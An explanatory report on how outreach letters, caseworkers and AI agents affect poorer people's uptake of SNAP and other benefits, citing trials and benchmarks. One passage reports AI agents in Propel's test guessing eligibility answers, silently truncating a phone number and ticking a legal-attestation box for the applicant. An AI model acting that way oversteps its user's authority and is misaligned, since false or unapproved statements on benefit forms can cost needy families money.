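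In the cases that show where poorer people fell behind, it was mostly in using the service or acting on the advice. The soundness of the advice made the difference only in the simulation. But most of the older studies could not have found a difference in soundness, because everyone got the same text message, the same earnings figures or a portfolio from the same formula. So these results don't show that better models, which mainly improve soundness, would do little about the gap. An LLM writes a new answer for each user, so differences in soundness could grow as AI replaces uniform advice.

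In the cases where people who started behind gained the most, someone else had usually taken the first step for them, as employers did in France and researchers did in Argentina.

To test a design choice properly, researchers have to compare versions of a service that differ mainly in that choice. They have done this for only some choices. Few of the comparisons included richer people, so they seldom show whether a choice narrows the gap.

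### Eligibility and minimum balances

When Wealthfront lowered its minimum balance, it attracted people with a few thousand dollars but not people with a few hundred. This suggests that lowering a threshold mostly helps those just below it.

To restrict a service to poor people, the provider has to find them, preferably without giving them another form to fill in. One method is to use the records of a programme they already belong to, as Michigan did with free school meals. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, used it for SNAP, the US food assistance programme often called food stamps. From a list of Pennsylvanians on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, they picked 31,888 people aged 60 or over who did not get SNAP but were probably eligible. The method misses a lot of people, because only about a fifth of older people nationwide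 with low incomes and no SNAP are on Medicaid.

### Telling people or doing it for them

This is the best-tested choice. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo randomly divided the Pennsylvanians into three groups. One group got a letter from the state about their likely eligibility, with the state's phone number. Another got almost the same letter, but with the number of a non-profit, Benefits Data Trust. Its staff estimated the caller's benefit, filled in the application, helped collect documents and submitted everything. The third group got no letter.

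| Result | No letter | Information | Information and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled within nine months | 5.8% | 10.5% | 17.6% |
| Average monthly benefit of those who enrolled | $146 | $115 | $101 |
| Share of enrollees on the $16 minimum | 19% | 31% | 37% |
| Outreach cost per extra enrollee | n/a | $20 | $60 |

About 30% of people called in each of the two groups that got letters, so the offer of help did not attract more callers. But it made callers about twice as likely to enrol (45% versus 23%).

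SNAP pays less to people with higher incomes. The falling average therefore means that people who enrolled because of the letters were less needy than those who would have enrolled anyway. Their own average benefit can be worked out from the table:

average for extra enrollees = (17.6 × $101 − 5.8 × $146) ÷ (17.6 − 5.8) ≈ $79 a month

The same calculation for information alone gives about $77. People who enrolled in response to the letters were also less sick than the usual enrollee and more likely to have English as their main language. The 70% who never called looked needier on all these measures.

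Everyone in the study was on Medicaid, so the money still went to poor people. For every 100 people, information and help together added about $930 a month in benefits, compared with about $360 for information alone. Help moved much more money to poor households, but the neediest of them were the least likely to get it.

Information alone worked better here than it did with the student aid form, where it had no measurable effect. Many older people may not have known about SNAP. Fewer than 3% of those in the study had applied in the previous ten years, and surveys suggest that about half of eligible people who don't get SNAP don't know they qualify.

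In France, information had little effect. *Take-up of Social Benefits* (Castell, Gurgand and colleagues, 2025) reports two national experiments with job seekers. In the first, people got an email linking to an online calculator that worked out which benefits they could claim. Two-thirds clicked on the link and 18% completed the calculation straight away, but the people emailed were not significantly more likely to start receiving a benefit.

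In the second experiment, half of 60,000 job seekers were invited to meet a social worker, in person or by phone. At the meeting, the social worker checked their eligibility for 15 benefits and helped them apply. Only 21% of those invited had a meeting, but the meeting made them 29% more likely to receive a new benefit. The meetings had no effect on health benefits. A different agency ran those, so the social workers could explain them but not start the application.

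The job seekers who stayed away would probably have gained more than those who came. Castell and colleagues estimate that a meeting would have raised their chance of getting an income benefit by 19 percentage points, compared with 7 points for those who came. That estimate depends on a statistical model, but it agrees with the result from Pennsylvania. The same obstacles that stop people from applying for a benefit seem to stop them from asking for help with it.

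More intensive outreach isn't always better. *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up*, by Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, reports four experiments with 542,804 households in California, many of them at risk of missing stimulus payments or tax credits. According to Harvard Kennedy School, complex or expensive approaches did not necessarily do better than light-touch ones.

### AI agents that complete applications

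Benefits Data Trust's service cost about $7 for every person who got a letter. An AI agent might do the same work for less. Nava's *Form-Filling Assistant* estimates that $228 billion in benefits from seven big US programmes went unclaimed in 2022. But no completed trial appears to have measured whether people receive more benefits, refunds or student aid when an AI agent fills in the forms.

Researchers have mostly tested accuracy, which has improved quickly for tax returns. In July 2025, the best models calculated fewer than a third of the returns in *TaxCalcBench* (2025) correctly, even when given all the necessary information. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on returns from the same collection. GPT-6 got 66% of them completely right with web search and 38% without it.

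Han and colleagues then had GPT-6 translate the tax forms into a computer program. They ran the program on a separate set of returns with known answers, and the model rewrote each part that gave a wrong figure. The finished program got all 51 of the new returns right. With the same method, most of the other models produced programs that got 73% to 95% right. This is a good reason to let an AI write or use checked software instead of doing the sums itself.

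A checked program still needs the right facts. *TaxLab*, a benchmark of 55 invented cases from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, required agents to notice missing facts and ask a simulated taxpayer for them. The most reliable agent, Claude Opus 5.5, got every key field right in 64% of cases.

AI agents have made other mistakes on benefit forms. For *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*, Propel, which makes an app for people on SNAP, asked ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork to complete applications in California and Florida for an invented woman. Both found the right website and entered most of her details correctly. But her phone number had one digit too many, and both agents dropped the last digit instead of asking. They also guessed at answers that could affect her eligibility and ticked a box to confirm that she had read a legal statement. Neither finished within an hour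 without help. Propel describes the test as exploratory, and newer agents may well do better.

In a pilot in Riverside County, California, an AI agent assisted the caseworker instead. While the caseworker talked to a family, the agent searched the available databases, listed what was missing and filled in the forms. It marked the fields it had completed and showed where the data came from. The caseworker then corrected and approved the result. About a dozen staff used the tool and liked having more time to talk to clients, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026). Nava (2026), which developed the tool, announced the end of the pilot in August but gave no figures for errors or extra benefits received.

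A randomised trial in New Haven, Connecticut, should give better evidence, but its results have not been published. In *Reducing Frictions in Access to Childcare*, Neilson and Zimmerman (2026) planned to include about 1,000 families whose children had not got a place in public pre-kindergarten. Half would get the usual information, and half would also get a chatbot and an AI agent that can complete childcare and subsidy applications with a parent's permission. The main outcomes include how many families get a subsidy and how many children get a childcare place.

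### Less effort, costlier errors

An adviser that acts for people does tasks that many of them never get round to. It also makes mistakes harder to avoid, because a person can ignore bad advice, but a form has consequences once an agency receives it. If an agent wrongly guesses that an applicant has no other income, the family might receive too much and have to pay it back. If it wrongly guesses that the applicant does have other income, the family could lose a benefit it needs.

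The gains and losses may also fall on different people. Suppose an agent leads 12 more families in every 100 to claim $80 a month each, but its errors cost two families who would have applied anyway $146 a month each. The net gain is $960 − $292 = $668 a month. But if these families resemble the Pennsylvanians, the two that lose out are needier than the 12 that gain.

Software can make the same mistake for everyone at once. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* describes a feature that Intuit added to TurboTax in 2015, which used customers' tax data to apply for SNAP on their behalf. Intuit named itself as their authorised representative and faxed the forms. States received applications that contained only symbols, and Intuit closed the service by the end of January.

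Propel proposes that an agent should prepare a form but not sign it, and that the applicant should be able to review every answer that affects eligibility. This gives applicants back some control but requires some effort from them. It also relies on them to notice errors in a form they may have found too hard to complete. A caseworker would notice more errors but would also cost more.

How much control people should keep probably depends on how easily they can undo an error. A robo-advisor can trade without asking because one poor trade in a diversified fund costs little. A false statement on a benefit form is more serious, and an AI agent filling in the form also needs payslips, bank details and perhaps a password.

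### Push or pull

Reminders have a measurable effect. Some of the Pennsylvanians got the information letter without the usual follow-up postcard eight weeks later, and 9.2% of them enrolled, compared with 11.2% of those who got both. The postcard cost about 35 cents. African farmers likewise responded to texts but rarely called a free hotline.

Most chatbots wait for a question, and adding reminders is an obvious improvement to try but may not be enough to narrow a gap. Better-off participants gained more from the digital exercise programmes even though those programmes sent plenty of reminders. Reminders also have to arrive at the right time. Unlike a benefits office, a chatbot company doesn't know when a family's renewal is due unless the family has told it.

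### A few checked recommendations or many suggestions

The losses of struggling business owners in Kenya suggest that weaker users would be safer with a short list of checked recommendations than with an open-ended adviser. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by randomly assigning people to one or the other.

Specific advice can matter. When SNAP payments stop, some people apply again, which restarts a 30-day process. Propel's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* explains that sending in a late report or a missing payslip might have restored the money sooner. A service that checks for the usual causes could point people to the quickest remedy.

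A short list covers only common problems. A family with an unusual problem, such as income from three irregular jobs, may need an adviser that can go beyond the list. Designers could give checked answers where they exist and send other questions to a person, but that brings back the cost of human advice.

### Asking questions before answering

Tests on AI models strongly support this choice, but we don't know how much it helps real applicants. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) contains 459 scenarios about SNAP, and policy experts checked its marking criteria. In a study published in June 2026, the company compared models under four conditions.

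| What the models could do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 28.2% |
| Search the web | 32.7% |
| Ask follow-up questions | 52.7% |
| Search and ask questions | 58.4% |

Asking questions helped about five times as much as searching the web. A structured prompt also improved LLMs' financial advice, although it gave the model the facts in advance instead of having the model ask for them.

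Vals AI's test used simulated applicants. Real people may misread a question, not know the answer, or give up partway through.

### Voice and local language

Spoken advice is plausibly important for people who cannot read well, but there is little direct evidence. The voice service for cotton farmers in Gujarat was popular, but Cole and Fernando did not compare it with a written version.

Language could matter for the same reason. The people who responded to the letters in Pennsylvania were more likely than other enrollees to have English as their main language, so the letters may have done less for people who mainly speak another language. In New Haven, every family given the chatbot can use it in English or Spanish, so the trial cannot isolate the benefit of offering Spanish.

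### A human helper

The most direct test is from farming. Mishra, Roopa HS and Bhatt (2026), in *Phygital extension drives climate-resilient smallholder transitions*, randomly divided 160 villages in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh into four equal groups, with 1,760 households in total. In the self-service villages, farmers used a phone app to look up advice about protecting their soil. In the agent villages, trained local people passed on the digital advice and gave demonstrations. The hybrid villages had both, and the comparison villages had neither.

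Between 2023 and 2025, the share of farmers who said they used drainage ditches rose by 40 to 49 percentage points more in the self-service and hybrid villages than in the comparison villages. For crop rotation, the difference was 6 to 9 points. The gains were generally smaller where agents worked without the app. None of the three methods did much to increase the use of practices farmers already knew well, such as applying organic manure. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the hybrid works best, but self-service came close.

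These effects look too large. Only 41% to 45% of the farmers had a smartphone. If nobody else had learned from the app, a 40-point rise would mean that almost every owner took up ditches because of it. Some farmers probably learned from relatives or neighbours. Farmers reported their own practices, and some may have overstated them, as some in Kenya seem to have done about lime. The researchers surveyed farmers about 29 practices but concentrated on a handful, including six that had improved. They do not give separate results for richer and poorer farmers.

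Observations in the villages suggest that women and adults who can't use a smartphone miss out. Many households had only one smartphone, and often only a schoolchild could use it. Women frequently had to ask a male relative to show them the advice. An agent may not solve this, because social norms also kept many women away from village meetings.

Other comparisons of people and software had mixed results. In the American diabetes trial, an app did about as well as human coaches. French job seekers ignored the calculator's results in one experiment but acted on them in the other, where a social worker started the application. The social worker's advantage may have been access to the benefits system rather than human presence, and an AI agent with the same access might do nearly as well.

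### Money or credit alongside advice

None of these experiments compared advice alone with the same advice plus cash or a loan, so the benefit of adding money is plausible but untested. Michigan's tuition guarantee comes closest to a test, but it seems to have worked mainly by removing uncertainty.

The reason to provide money along with advice is that some people believed the advice but could not follow it, as probably happened to the poorest Dominican boys. In Uttar Pradesh, more farmers learned about green manuring (growing a crop to plough back into the soil), but its use stagnated. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the labour and time it takes.

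A useful trial would need four groups: one with advice, one with money, one with both and one with neither. Then:

extra effect of combining them = effect of both − effect of advice − effect of money

If having money barely changes how much advice helps, a charity could spend its budget on whichever of the two works better for the price. If money makes advice much more useful, giving poor people advice without money wastes much of the advice.

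### What better models can and cannot fix

Better models should reduce the problems of vague questions, unfamiliar languages and generic answers, and do so at little cost. In June 2026, the highest score in Vals AI's study was 68.1%. By October, Claude Opus 5 had reached 76.9% at $3.95 per test, and MiMo V2.6 Flash had scored 67.6% at 3 cents per test, nearly matching the expensive model that led in June.

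That progress is uneven. GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, about ten points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the best model failed nearly a quarter of the time, partly because it lacked information. Models struggled with questions about what a particular local office does, such as how to reschedule a missed interview. Agencies often do not publish the answers, and even a more capable model could not look up a rule that appears only in a caseworker's manual.

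An AI model can't give a family savings or persuade a bank to lend to it, except by helping the family claim money it is already owed. It can do more about a lack of time, but only for some tasks. An agent that completes a 20-page form can save a parent with two jobs an evening, but it can't take a daily walk or attend three more years of school for them.

Better answers may slowly earn trust, but only from people who try the service. Some distrust is sensible when agents tick legal boxes for their users. Familiar institutions can help build trust. The Pennsylvanians' letters came from the head of the state's human services department, whereas many American families threw away college advice from an organisation they had never heard of.

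Developers can also instruct a model to recommend only what a user can afford, but the Kenyan assistant already had instructions to avoid expensive ideas, and the struggling owners who used it still ended up with lower profits.
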